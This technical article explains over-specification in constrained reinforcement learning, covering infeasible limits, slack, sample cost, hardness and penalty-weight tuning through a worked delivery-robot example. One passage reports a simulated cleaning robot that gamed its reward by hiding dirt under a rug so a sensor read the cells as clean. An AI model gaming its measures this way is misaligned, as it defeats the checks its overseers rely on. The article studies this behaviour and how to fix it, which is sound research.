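# Too many objectives and safety constraints in the training of learned systems

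## Objectives, constraints and what counts as asking for too much

In machine learning, over-specification means imposing so many requirements on a system, or such strict ones, that training cannot meet them together, or meets them only slowly or unstably. The problem arises because designers usually want several things at once. Someone training a delivery robot, for example, wants many deliveries, few collisions and punctual arrivals. Each requirement shrinks the set of behaviours the designer would accept, and the set can become so small that training has trouble finding anything in it, or even become empty.

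The idea has its clearest mathematical form in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving scores. At each step the system observes its surroundings and takes an action, and a program written by the designer returns a number, the reward. The system's policy, today usually a neural network, is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Training gradually changes the network to maximize the total reward over a whole run. The total matters more than any single step because consequences can arrive late. For example, a shortcut that saves the robot ten seconds now may leave it stuck behind a crowd. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats the subject as a framework for sequential decisions under uncertainty, delayed consequences and limited information.

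All of this assumes that a designer can express any task as one number to maximise, an assumption known as the reward hypothesis. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that even if the hypothesis is true, the number may not have a simple formula. They wanted a video game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time and staying off forbidden ground 99% of the time. Stating those percentages directly is much easier than finding a reward formula that produces them.

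### Reward under limits

The usual model for stating them directly is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. The CMDP adds costs. A cost is a number that counts an unwanted event or quantity, such as a collision or a minute of delay, and each cost comes with a limit. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, the book that later work cites for the model, had engineering systems in mind, in which a single controller has to keep delays and losses low and throughput high. His controller minimises one cost while the others stay under their limits. Work on reinforcement learning puts a reward in the place of that first cost:

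$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_k}(\pi)\le d_k,\qquad k=1,\dots,K$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $J_R(\pi)$ is the total reward that it collects on average, $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is the total of the $k$-th cost that it runs up on average, $d_k$ is the limit on that cost, and $K$ is the number of constraints. Reward and cost totals have the same form:

$$J_f(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t} f(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

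The function $f$ is the reward or one of the costs, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later values of $f$ count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over all random outcomes.

A policy is feasible if it meets every constraint, and a problem is feasible if such a policy exists. The margin by which a policy stays inside a limit is its slack. The solution of a CMDP is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraints as ones that "restrict the set of allowable policies", so an infeasible policy is excluded however high its reward. The paper calculates each cost as a long-run average per step instead of a discounted total, but the same logic applies.

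### The three-mode robot

A small invented example makes the formula concrete. A delivery robot can make each run in one of three modes, with these made-up figures:

| Mode | Reward per run | Chance of bumping something | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Careful | 6 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A policy for this robot is a mix: it sets the share of runs that the robot makes in each mode. There are two costs, bumps and late arrivals, and the example ignores discounting. Suppose the designer limits bumps to 0.11 per run and lateness to 0.50. The best policy is then half fast and half careful:

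- reward: $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 6 = 8$
- bumps: $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.11$
- lateness: $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.50 = 0.25$

The robot is already at the bump limit but is within the lateness limit by 0.25. Replacing more of the careful runs with fast ones would raise the reward but break the bump limit. Parking the robot on occasional runs would allow slightly more fast runs, but the reward they added would be far less than the reward lost by parking.

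The answer is typically a mixture, as it is here. In an ordinary Markov decision process, there is always a best policy that is deterministic. Roy and colleagues note, following Altman, that this is no longer true in general once there are constraints, so the search has to include policies that randomise. If the robot had to use one mode all the time, fast would break the bump limit, parked would break the lateness limit, and careful would earn only 6.

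### Objective, soft penalty, hard constraint

Suppose the designer of this robot wants fewer bumps. One option is to make the number of bumps an objective, a quantity that training should improve as far as it can, alongside deliveries and punctuality. Objectives usually conflict. None of the robot's three modes beats another on every count, since a mode that bumps less also earns less and arrives late more often. The outcomes in which no requirement can improve without another getting worse form a Pareto front, and somebody still has to choose one of them.

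A soft penalty sets the trade-off between deliveries and bumps indirectly. The designer chooses a penalty weight, the amount of reward deducted for each bump, and training maximises the reward that remains. A policy can therefore cause any number of bumps if its deliveries earn enough reward to offset them. A hard constraint instead sets a limit on bumps. A policy that exceeds the limit is unacceptable however much reward it earns, and a policy within the limit gains nothing by reducing bumps further.

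Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that deep learning practice blurs the last two. A penalty weight sets how strongly training weighs the requirement against the task, but only indirectly determines how well the trained model meets the requirement. Their example is a language model that must give no unsafe responses. Under a penalty, it may end up giving a few in return for slightly more helpfulness, a trade-off that nobody specified. They also worry about accountability, because lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement as surely as raising a limit does, but is less visible and can pass for routine tuning.

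Ramirez and colleagues argue for constraints only when a requirement is non-negotiable. They concede that a penalty is often the better description of a preference, or of a proxy quantity with no meaningful threshold, because a constraint would impose a sharper cutoff than the problem has. This matters for over-specification because a designer who turns every preference into a limit rules out acceptable policies, leaving fewer to choose from when a non-negotiable requirement is added.

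"Hard" can also mean several things. The limits in the CMDP formula hold on average, so the robot can meet its bump limit and still hit something on any given run. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, sort limits into seven common forms. Some bound the expected total cost, as above. Others require the total cost to stay within the limit with probability 1, and the strictest require the cost at every step to do so. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds a version that bounds the expected onward cost after every history that a policy can reach, which prevents a policy from making up for a bad stretch with good behaviour elsewhere. If the limit of 0.11 applied to each run once it had begun, the half-and-half robot would break it, because a robot that has just set out on a fast run has a 0.20 chance of a bump,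 however gentle its other runs are.

A designer can ask for too much without adding objectives or constraints, by making an existing constraint too strict. In *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) train systems under the requirement that a chosen share of runs be safe. They set the share at 90% and remark that 100% would make the policy highly conservative.

### When the request is too much

The simplest case of over-specification is a set of requirements that no policy can meet. The feasible set is then empty, and more training, more data or a larger network of the same kind will not change that.

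In other cases an acceptable policy exists, but training takes far longer to reach it. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes one cause, in experiments on steering a simple simulated vehicle safely to a target. The system received the reward for reaching the target safely only at the end of a successful run, so that reward gave no information about how to improve a policy that never succeeded. According to the paper, this can make learning slow or even unstable. To avoid this, the experimenters trained in stages, starting with the safest policy they could obtain and moving towards a balance of safety and cost. The learned routes were cautious, possibly because of that starting point.

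The remaining outcome is instability, where training jumps between policies or drifts away from good ones instead of settling. Roy and colleagues trace one form of it to methods that keep raising the weight on a constraint while the policy violates it. If the required behaviour takes a long time to discover, the weight can grow so large that each update to the policy overshoots. They also describe progress on the main task stopping as constraints accumulate, because the feasible policies fall into separate regions with no smooth path between them. Ramirez and colleagues, who favour constraints, acknowledge that constrained training of neural networks may oscillate or even diverge.

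These outcomes can look alike from the outside. *SpecRLBench* (2026) tests systems on instructions in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "reach this region and never enter that one". GenZ-LTL, a method in the benchmark that treats safety as a hard constraint, has the lowest rate of violations, but its success rate still drops as the instructions grow more complex and put more regions off limits. It is unclear from the drop alone whether good policies had become scarce or the method was failing to find them, and the benchmark also places systems in situations unlike their training, which causes separate difficulties. Current deep reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find the best policy, as Roy and colleagues stress, so a failed training run does not prove that the designer's requirements were impossible to meet.

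Slowness and instability also have no natural threshold, whereas an empty feasible set is a mathematical fact about the problem. Whether a month of training is too slow depends on the designer's budget, and a better algorithm may shorten the training to a day without changing the requirements.

### Asking for the wrong thing, or for too little

Over-specification is easy to confuse with misspecification, in which the designer asks for the wrong thing, so training can succeed completely and still produce behavior the designer did not want. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a simulated cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The reward was the number of cells that a cheap sensor did not read as dirty. The robot could carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and the sensor gave the same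 reading either way. After training, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24, having covered two patches of dirt and taken none to the bin.

Underspecification, the opposite of over-specification, occurs when many different policies fit what the designer asked for and training returns an arbitrary one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions, whereas over-specification resembles a system with more equations than unknowns, which usually has none. They trained the same model several times on the same data, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, the number that starts off the computer's random choices. The models did equally well on ordinary test data but differed on tests that imitated conditions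 of real use. They found this effect in every application they examined, from medical imaging to language processing. They studied models that make predictions rather than policies that act, but the definition also applies to policies.

The three problems are connected, because the natural remedy for asking for the wrong thing or for too little is to ask for more. Osei repaired the cleaning robot by adding a penalty for covering dirt and for ending a run with dirt still on board. The robot stopped covering dirt and took two of the four patches to the bin within its 40 steps. The penalty was not enough by itself, because proper cleaning takes a chain of correct actions that random trial rarely finds, so Osei also supplied recorded demonstrations. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote those recordings, and the robot's real cleaning fell back towards its old level. This is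 one toy world with one fixed layout, but in it an entirely justified requirement still made the task harder to learn.

Adding requirements does not always reduce performance. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that steering training towards models that behave sensibly in real use need not lower ordinary test performance, which makes sense if many models could do equally well on the test to begin with. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that searches for a tighter version of a loose specification. Any run that satisfies the tighter version also satisfies the original. AutoSpec can miss a refinement that exists and, according to the paper, is most likely to do so when hardly any run satisfies the original specification.

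## When requirements leave no acceptable policy, or almost none

When the delivery robot still breaks one of its limits after training, an engineer who calls the problem infeasible may mean that no possible policy meets the limits, that such a policy exists but the network cannot represent it or lacks an observation it depends on, or that the network could represent the policy but training did not find it. If the limits conflict, the designer has to relax one of them. If the network cannot represent the policy, it needs memory or better sensors. If training cannot find the policy, the training method needs replacing. An engineer who mistakes a training failure for a conflict between limits may give up a safety requirement that the robot could have met.

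### Proving that two limits clash

The three-mode robot could easily meet its designer's original limits of 0.11 bumps per run and 0.50 for lateness. The designer now lowers the lateness limit to 0.20 without changing the bump limit. Either limit is easy to meet by itself, since a robot that always drives carefully causes 0.02 bumps per run and one that always drives fast is never late.

No policy meets both requirements. If the robot never parks, the bump limit allows at most half of its runs to be fast, and driving the other half carefully gives a lateness of 0.25. Parking on some runs allows slightly more fast ones, up to 55% if the robot parks on all the rest, but every parked run is late, so total lateness rises, reaching 0.45 in that case. The lowest lateness the bump limit allows is therefore 0.25.

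Going through the modes one by one works here because there are only three of them. A more general proof uses weights. For each mode, take the amount by which each cost exceeds its limit, multiply the bump excess by 2.75 and the lateness excess by 1, and add the two:

| Mode | Bump excess | Lateness excess | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.09 | −0.20 | 0.0475 |
| Careful | −0.09 | 0.30 | 0.0525 |
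| Parked | −0.11 | 0.80 | 0.4975 |

The weighted sum is at least 0.0475 for every mode. The sum for a mix of modes lies between the lowest and highest of these values, so it is also at least 0.0475. But a policy that met both limits would have a sum of zero or less, because neither cost would exceed its limit. So no policy meets both limits. Checking this takes only simple arithmetic and doesn't require trusting whoever found the weights.

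Any weight between about 2.22 and 3.33 would work as well as 2.75. Switching a run from fast to careful saves 0.18 bumps and adds 0.50 late arrivals, or about 2.78 late arrivals per bump avoided, and the weight has to be near that rate. As the designer raises the lateness limit towards 0.25, the range of weights that work narrows. At 0.25 no weight works, because the half-and-half policy meets both limits.

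Weights of this kind exist whenever a linear problem is infeasible. They form a Farkas certificate, named after a result in linear algebra, Farkas' lemma. As Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, state the lemma, exactly one of these is true for any matrix $A$ and vector $b$:

$$\exists\,x\ge 0:\; Ax\le b\qquad\text{or}\qquad \exists\,y\ge 0:\; A^{\top}y\ge 0\;\text{ and }\; b^{\top}y<0$$

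In the robot's case $x$ holds the amounts of fast, careful and parked driving, and

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.09&-0.09&-0.11\\-0.20&0.30&0.80\\-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad y=\begin{pmatrix}2.75\\1\\0.0475\end{pmatrix}$$

The top two rows keep each cost within its limit. The bottom row requires the amounts to add up to at least 1, which rules out the empty answer of not driving (amounts that add up to more than 1 can be scaled down to shares). Multiplying out gives $A^{\top}y=(0,\,0.005,\,0.45)$ and $b^{\top}y=-0.0475$. This $y$ satisfies the right-hand alternative, so no $x$ can satisfy the left-hand one.

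The lemma also covers robots that make many decisions in a row. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the unknowns become the expected number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Average rewards and costs are weighted sums of these numbers, so a CMDP with limits on averages is also a linear problem. Baier and colleagues study questions such as whether a policy can reach a goal with probability at least 0.9 while running into an error with probability at most 0.2. They want certificates because researchers have found bugs in the software that answers such questions. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an algorithm that returns a certificate for its answer, whether or not a suitable policy exists.

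All this requires a model with known probabilities, which nobody has for a robot that steers by camera through a crowded building. An engineer can build and certify a simplified model, but the proof applies to the building only as far as the model is accurate. Constraints can conflict because a designer demands too much, but they can also conflict when a program infers them from data. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) points out that this learning may itself raise the chance that the constraints are infeasible.

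### Policies that the network cannot express

With a lateness limit of 0.30, the robot's problem is feasible again. Any mix of 40% to 50% fast runs, with the rest careful, meets both limits. But no single mode does, so software that must always use the same mode has no acceptable policy. Engineers can run into this by accident. Many training methods use a randomised policy and leave it to the engineer to switch off the randomness afterwards, so that the system always takes its most probable action. A robot trained to make 45% of its runs fast and 55% careful would then drive carefully every time and be late on half its runs.

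Missing memory has a similar effect. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gives an example in which a run begins in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to the same third state. In that state, the policy chooses between an action that earns 1 and costs 1 and an action that earns and costs nothing. Runs from one starting state are allowed no later cost, while runs from the other are allowed a cost of 1. A policy that remembers where the run began can take the costly action only in runs that allow it. A policy that uses only the current state cannot tell the two kinds of run apart, so it must never take the costly action and earns nothing. Knowing the time step would not help, since both kinds of run reach the third state at the same step. If the designer also required any positive minimum reward, every policy without memory would be unacceptable, and extra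 training or extra layers would not change that.

### Policies that training does not reach

Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a small problem that has an acceptable policy which a natural training method never finds. A failure state, two ordinary positions and a goal lie in a row. In the ordinary position next to the failure state, the system chooses to move left or right, and it moves the way it chose with probability 0.7. In the position next to the goal, it has no choice, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 or slips back with probability 0.7. The system loses a point at every step, which favours short runs, including those that end quickly in failure. The limit on the probability of failure is 0.85.

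A system that always goes right fails 59% of the time, which is within the limit, while one that always goes left fails 89% of the time, which exceeds it. The training method evaluates the current policy, then switches to the action with the highest reward among those that appear to meet the limit. When the policy is "right", the method calculates an 82% chance of failure if the system goes left once and right ever after. That is within the limit, and left gives shorter runs, so the method switches to "left". The system then goes left every time and fails 89% of the time, so the method switches back. The cycle never ends because the method estimates the risk of going left once as if the system will go right afterwards, but the new policy keeps going left.

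Lee and colleagues propose an algorithm that prevents this flipping. They also observed that the oscillation can look like ordinary random variation under some training settings, and they expect neural networks to make this confusion more likely.

### Telling them apart

The surest way to separate the three is to remove the difficulties one at a time. The engineer starts with a simplified model that has finitely many states and solves the linear problem without a network or trial-and-error training. If the solver returns a certificate that no policy meets the limits, the limits conflict, at least in the model.

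If the solver finds an acceptable policy instead, the engineer trains the network to copy it, using situations paired with the policy's probability for each action. If the copy meets the limits, this proves that the network could express an acceptable policy, so the problem was in the original training. If the copy breaks the limits until the network is given memory or an extra sensor, the original network lacked information that the policy needed.

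These tests are better at proving that an acceptable policy exists than at ruling one out. A network that cannot copy one acceptable policy might still express another, and copying is a form of training, which can fail. Where there is no usable model, a rougher check is to ignore the reward and train the system only to reduce its largest excess over any limit. If the resulting policy meets every limit, the limits are compatible, but a failure is only weak evidence that they clash. A Lagrange multiplier that keeps rising is similarly weak evidence. Some hand-designed controllers signal when they have found no solution, whereas a trained network outputs an action regardless.

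### Safe now and safe for ever

Limits on averages are either feasible or infeasible for the whole problem, but whether a requirement can be met at every step depends on where the system starts. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a state as feasible if some policy can keep the constraint satisfied at every step from then on. These states make up the maximum feasible region. Each policy also has its own feasible region, the states from which it stays safe, and this region always lies inside the maximum.

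A car heading for a wall shows why being safe now is not enough. At 10 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 10 metres per second every second, the car needs about 5 metres to stop. If it is 4 metres from the wall, it has not hit anything yet, but no policy can prevent a crash. A limit on the average over all runs could still be met despite a few such starts, if the other runs went well enough. But a single such start is enough to break a requirement that applies to every run, so demanding safety from every possible start makes the problem infeasible before training begins.

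Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied this braking problem with a simulated car. The reward penalised hard braking, and the distance to the obstacle always had to stay above zero. They trained a small neural network and recorded, at several stages, the combinations of speed and distance from which it could avoid a crash. After 10 rounds of training, this region of speeds and distances was small, and the car crashed from many high-speed starts that it could have survived. After 10,000 rounds, with the requirement unchanged, the region had grown close to the best achievable. The avoidable crashes came from an unfinished policy, and someone who tested the network only in the early rounds would have judged the problem far harder than it was.

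Some methods require every update to satisfy the full constraint, but early in training a randomly initialised policy may need many updates before it can do so. Yang and colleagues (2023) describe how such methods then focus only on reducing violations, which delays progress on the reward and makes the policy overly cautious.

Infeasibility in the braking study has two causes, poor training and a badly designed constraint. A constraint can be too weak as well as too strict. To show this, Yang and colleagues used a planning controller, which at every step computes the best actions over a short stretch ahead. They call a state "initially feasible" when some policy satisfies the controller's constraint from that state, and "endlessly feasible" when such a policy will also exist at every later step. With a short look-ahead, the controller accepted states from which a crash was already unavoidable.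 It also drove too aggressively early on and crashed from starting states where a crash could have been avoided. A longer look-ahead made the constraint stricter, so fewer states were initially feasible, but more were endlessly feasible. At 10 steps the two sets nearly coincided.

An overly strict constraint had the opposite effect, making the feasible region far smaller by excluding states from which the car could have stopped in time. One of their constraints required the distance to the obstacle to be at least $k$ times the square of the speed. With $k=0.05$, a car at 10 metres per second must keep 5 metres away, which matches what the brakes can do. With $k=0.5$, it must keep 50 metres away. Under the larger value, the car began braking at once when it could have carried on for a while.

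### Slack, and the data that it saves

Between a problem with plenty of acceptable policies and one with none there are problems where hardly any remain. Slater's condition, a standard assumption in constrained optimisation, requires that some policy have slack in every constraint at once. To measure how comfortably a problem meets the condition, take each policy's smallest slack across the constraints and then find the policy for which this is largest. The result is the Slater constant, written $\zeta$. For the three-mode robot, with the bump limit fixed at 0.11, it depends on the lateness limit as follows:

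| Lateness limit | Slater constant | Share of fast runs that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.066 | 13% |
| 0.30 | 0.013 | 43% |
| 0.26 | 0.0026 | 49% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.20 | −0.013 | 57% |

At 0.25 an acceptable policy exists, but it meets both limits exactly and Slater's condition fails. At 0.20 the constant is negative, so even the best compromise violates some limit by 0.013.

A small Slater constant makes learning expensive. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many samples a learner needs from a simulator that can be started in any state with any action. They considered two demands. Under relaxed feasibility, the learned policy may fall short of the best reward by $\varepsilon$ and may also exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility it may fall short on reward by $\varepsilon$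 but may not break the limit at all. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are

$$N_{\text{relaxed}}\approx\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^{3}\varepsilon^{2}},\qquad N_{\text{strict}}\approx\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^{5}\varepsilon^{2}\zeta^{2}}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The relaxed figure does not contain $\zeta$ and is the same as for a problem with no constraint. The strict figure grows as the inverse square of the slack, so halving the slack quadruples the data. With the largest slack possible, $1/(1-\gamma)$, the two formulas coincide. Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, which means that no cleverer algorithm can escape the dependence on $\zeta$ in the worst case.

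This is because a small error in the estimated cost can lead to a large loss of reward. If the learner slightly overestimates the cost of the best policy, it may reject that policy as infeasible and lose reward roughly equal to the error divided by $(1-\gamma)\zeta$. To lose no more than $\varepsilon$, the learner has to estimate the cost to within about $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$. Statistical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data. The algorithm also aims slightly inside the limit so that the remaining error does not carry the policy over it, and this margin has to fit within the slack.

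If the same rule held for the robot, lowering its lateness limit from 0.50 to 0.30 would divide the slack by 5 and multiply the data needed by 25. Lowering it to 0.26 would multiply the data by 625. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem covers a single constraint and the hardest problems of each size. But a designer who tightened the limit in small steps would need very large amounts of data well before training became impossible. The designer would also find it hard to tell how close the limit was to being impossible to meet, because by the same analysis the data needed to estimate $\zeta$ to within a factor of two also grows as $1/\zeta^{2}$.

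Other settings show the same dependence. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, studied a learner that has no simulator and must gather data by acting from the start of each run. Meeting the strict demand again requires a number of runs proportional to $1/\zeta^{2}$, and the extra runs are again unnecessary if small violations are acceptable. For problems that count long-run average reward instead of a discounted total, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) contains a lower bound that also grows as $1/\zeta^{2}$. All three results assume a finite table of states and actions, so they give no figures for a neural network that generalises from one state to another. Such a network still has to estimate from samples whether it meets its constraints, and it would be surprising if it did not need more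 data when there is little slack.

### When even a perfect model does not help

Even when every probability is known, finding an acceptable policy can take too much computation. Whether it does depends heavily on the kind of policy the designer will accept. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives a good reason to dislike randomised policies, which is that a self-driving car might change lanes at random. But randomised policies under average limits are easy to compute with the linear methods described above, while computing the best deterministic policy under the same limits is NP-hard. Nobody has found an algorithm for any NP-hard problem that stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

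The number of constraints also affects how hard the problem is. With two limits on averages, it is NP-hard to find even one deterministic policy that meets both. A single chance constraint, which bounds the probability of something unsafe, is enough to make the search NP-hard. McMahan's algorithm efficiently finds a near-optimal deterministic policy when there is just one limit on an average, or one limit that must hold with certainty, either on the total cost of a run or on the running total at every step. It cannot handle two such limits because, as McMahan notes, the problem then becomes impossible to approximate efficiently.

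The difficulty comes from requiring fixed choices. Suppose the delivery robot has 30 routes and must use one of its three modes on each. There are $3^{30}$ possible plans, about 206 trillion, with no intermediate plans between them. If the robot may randomise, a plan consists of 90 shares, one for each mode on each route, which can be adjusted smoothly, and a laptop can find the best plan almost at once. The fixed version resembles the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit in a bag. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) establishes that link formally for limits on the running total, where the problem is already hard with one state and two actions.

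Allowing a policy to use memory can matter as much as allowing it to randomize. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* studies limits that apply afresh after every history a policy can reach. Under these limits, finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, and tolerating small violations does not make it easy. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for policies that use the whole history, even though the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. The resulting policy comes close to the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most a chosen small amount. The algorithm avoids writing the policy out in full by keeping a running target for future reward and cost, which it uses at each step to compute an action and a new target.

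Hardness results describe the worst problems of a given type, so a particular robot's problem may still be easy. But they add a possible explanation when training fails. Even if the limits are compatible and the network is large enough, the designer may have required a deterministic or memoryless policy when acceptable policies of that kind are very hard to find.

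## Combining requirements with fixed weights

The simplest way to train a system on several requirements is to give each cost a fixed penalty weight and combine everything into one weighted sum:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)-\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,J_{C_k}(\pi)$$

Here $w_k$ is the penalty weight on the $k$-th cost. This weighted sum is an ordinary reward, so any reinforcement learning method can maximise it. But the limits $d_k$ no longer appear in the formula, so the designer has to find weights for which the best policy stays within them.

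The policies a weighted sum can find depend on the shape of the Pareto front. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every requirement and better on at least one, and the front is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates. For example, if the three-mode robot drives fast on one run in ten and parks on the rest, it earns 1 and causes 0.02 bumps per run. Always driving carefully causes the same number of bumps but earns 6, so it dominates the mix of fast and parked runs.

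If we count only reward and bumps, the robot's front is a line with one bend. It runs from always parked (no reward, no bumps) to always careful (6 reward, 0.02 bumps), then to always fast (10 reward, 0.20 bumps). Points between these are mixes of the two neighbouring modes. The robot gains 300 reward per extra bump by going from parked to careful, but only 22.2 by going from careful to fast.

### One weight for the robot's bumps

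Suppose the designer wants to keep the robot within its bump limit of 0.11 and ignores lateness for now. The best policy is half fast and half careful, which earns 8. The designer tries to get it with a penalty weight $w$ on bumps, which makes a fast run worth $10-0.20w$ on average, a careful run $6-0.02w$ and a parked run 0:

| Penalty weight | Fast run | Careful run | Parked run | Best policy |
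|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 0 | always fast |
| 22.2 (exactly 200/9) | 5.56 | 5.56 | 0 | any mix of fast and careful |
| 50 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | always careful |
| 300 | −50 | 0 | 0 | any mix of careful and parked |
| 400 | −70 | −2.0 | 0 | always parked |

When the weight on bumps is below 22.2, the best policy is to drive fast on every run, which causes nearly twice as many bumps as the limit allows. Between 22.2 and 300, the best policy is to drive carefully on every run, which stays far below the limit but earns a quarter less reward than the half-and-half policy. Above 300, the best policy is to stay parked.

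No weight makes the half-and-half policy score higher than every other policy. If the robot drives fast on a share $p$ of its runs and carefully on the rest, its average score is $p(10-0.20w)+(1-p)(6-0.02w)$. This score is linear in $p$, so it is highest when the robot always drives fast or always drives carefully, unless the line is flat. The line is flat only at $w \approx 22.2$, where every mix, including all fast, gets the same score, so training does not favor the mix the designer wants.

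This makes the weight confusing to tune. The robot's behavior switches at a weight of 22.222…, so at 22.2 it always drives fast, and at 22.3 it always drives carefully and bumps into things a tenth as often. Raising the weight from 22.3 to 299 doesn't change its behavior.

The designer might accept a robot that is always careful, but a second limit can rule that out. With the lateness limit of 0.30, for example, using any one mode all the time breaks one of the two limits. Adding a penalty $v$ for each late arrival moves the tie between fast and careful to $w=(4+0.5v)/0.18$, but unless modes tie, the best policy still uses one mode all the time. So each pair of weights either produces an unacceptable policy or leaves acceptable and unacceptable policies tied.

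Forbidding mixes does not solve the problem either. Suppose the robot must use the same mode on every run and has a fourth mode, steady, which earns 7 and causes 0.10 bumps. Steady is the best mode within the bump limit, and no other mode dominates it. But it scores higher than careful only if the weight is below 12.5 and higher than fast only if the weight is above 30, so no weight gives it the highest score. On a graph of reward against bumps, steady lies below the straight line from careful to fast, and maximizing a weighted sum never selects an option that lies below the line between two others.

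Some training methods add a bonus for randomness, which makes the jump between modes more gradual. With a bonus of one unit of reward per unit of entropy (the standard measure of randomness), the original three-mode robot would drive fast on about 60% of runs at a weight of 20, 50% at 22.2 and 38% at 25. The designer could then tune the weight to get the half-and-half policy. This works because training no longer maximises expected reward alone, and it fails if an engineer switches off the randomness afterwards.

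### Finding weights by trial and error

The designer of a real system cannot calculate the switching points, because they depend on probabilities that nobody knows. Designers usually guess the weights, train, look at the result and guess again. Roy and colleagues tested how well this works as constraints accumulate, using the video game character that has to reach a goal while looking at a marker and staying off lava. In the hardest version, the character also had to avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

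Each violation cost the character a fixed penalty. Roy and colleagues tried seven values for each penalty weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. For every combination they trained a policy for 3 million steps and then tested it on 1,000 runs:

| Constraints | Training runs | Policies that met the limits and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | many of the 7, with weights from 0.1 to 2 |
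| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The largest search used more than a billion steps and produced nothing usable. Later in the same paper, the character faces five constraints at once, and a grid like this would need 16,807 training runs.

The two successes show that workable weights exist for two constraints, and they may also exist for three despite the 343 failures. Neighbouring values on the grid differ by a factor of about two on average, so good weights could lie between them. The successful pairs were 0.10 with 2.0 and 0.25 with 1.0, and 0.10 is the lowest value that Roy and colleagues tried, so good weights could also lie outside the grid. Each combination had only one training run, so a good one could have failed because of an unlucky start, and 3 million steps may have been too few for the harder task. Training can also fail at good weights because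 one reward is easier to learn than another. And if only a particular mix of behaviours was acceptable, as with the delivery robot, a finer grid might not have helped.

The searches also differ in how hard their constraints are to satisfy. Roy and colleagues point out that looking at the marker hardly interferes with reaching the goal, while avoiding the lava interferes much more. They ran no search with lava alone, so it is unclear how much of the drop from many successes in 7 combinations to two in 49 came from adding a second constraint and how much from that constraint being harder to satisfy. They accept that expert knowledge or a better search strategy could save some of the work, but neither seems likely to make up for a sevenfold increase in combinations with each new constraint.

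Whether the designer uses penalties or bonuses can also matter. Roy and colleagues warn that a system that can end a run may learn to end it as soon as possible to avoid penalties, or to prolong it to collect more bonuses. A designer who replaces a penalty for looking away from the marker with an equal bonus for looking at it may therefore get quite different behaviour.

Engineers who trained walking robots had to balance even more terms. According to *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023), the rewards used to train the best controllers of the time often had ten or more terms, some of them penalties to protect the hardware or make the robot move naturally. Engineers adjusted the weights until the robot walked well. Seven values for each of ten weights would give over 280 million combinations, so they relied on experience and intuition. Kim and colleagues say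 this often took several months, but that is their general impression, and their paper proposes an alternative.

Kim and colleagues add that weights tuned for one robot may not suit another, because the same reward term produces different numbers on robots with different builds. A limit on how far a joint may bend has a physical meaning, and an engineer can often find that limit in the robot's description file. The team turned most requirements into constraints, which let them cut the reward to three terms and change only one weight between robots.

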